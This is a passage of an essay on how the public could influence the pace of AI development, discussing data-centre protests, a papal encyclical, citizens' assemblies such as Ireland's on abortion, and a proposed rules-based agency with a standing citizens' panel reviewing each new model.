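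Protest against data centres has had more immediate effects. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025. Residents succeed because councils can refuse planning permission, but a training run needs no comparable permit.

The Galway computer scientists report that Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, urges a slower pace of AI development. They call it thoughtful and well informed. Soon after his election in May 2025, Leo said he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on workers' rights responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed a similar challenge.

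A pope can publish when he likes and speaks to some 1.4 billion Catholics, most of whom live in countries with no say over American or Chinese laboratories, but he cannot make a company do anything. The 1891 letter had practical effects mainly over decades, through Catholic trade unions and political parties. Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment is a less encouraging precedent. Nan Li and colleagues found that Americans who had heard of it were not generally more worried about climate change, and that conservative Catholics who knew of it tended to think the Pope less credible on the subject.

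### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery so that the group roughly matches the population. Members hear from experts and opposing campaigners, discuss what they hear, and then vote on recommendations. This partly addresses the worry about uninformed voters, because members spend days on one question.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends discussing abortion between November 2016 and April 2017 and recommended legalising it. Politicians had avoided the subject for years. In May 2018, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had influence because the government had promised to respond and a referendum could put its recommendation into effect.

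Public deliberations on AI have so far had less power. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and gave the government their views on AI. In 2023, Meta held a forum on how chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The same year, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on them. These exercises show that ordinary people can give usable answers to questions about AI. In each case, though, the organisers chose the question, and nobody asked how fast a developer should work.

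### Acting between two models

Anthropic has recently released new models every two or three months. That is enough time for a protest or a papal statement, but neither can stop anything. It is too short for an election, or for an assembly set up from scratch, whose organisers need months to recruit and brief members.

The public could still have influence at that speed if it settled the main questions beforehand. In British monetary policy, the government sets an inflation target, and a Bank of England committee meets eight times a year to decide what interest rate will meet it. Legislators could similarly decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence developers must produce, and leave an agency to apply those rules to each model. Voters could then judge the rules and the agency's record every few years. This arrangement depends on an agency that has the public's trust and access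 to unreleased models, and no American agency currently has either.

A standing citizens' panel could handle questions that the rules don't cover. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for a series of assemblies. A panel on AI whose members already knew the subject could probably consider one new model in a few weekends. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for that.

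For such a panel to have influence, the developer would have to show it the evidence and wait for its report before proceeding. When residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed genetic research in 1976, the city had already suspended the riskier experiments, so they could deliberate for several months without the laboratories going ahead in the meantime.
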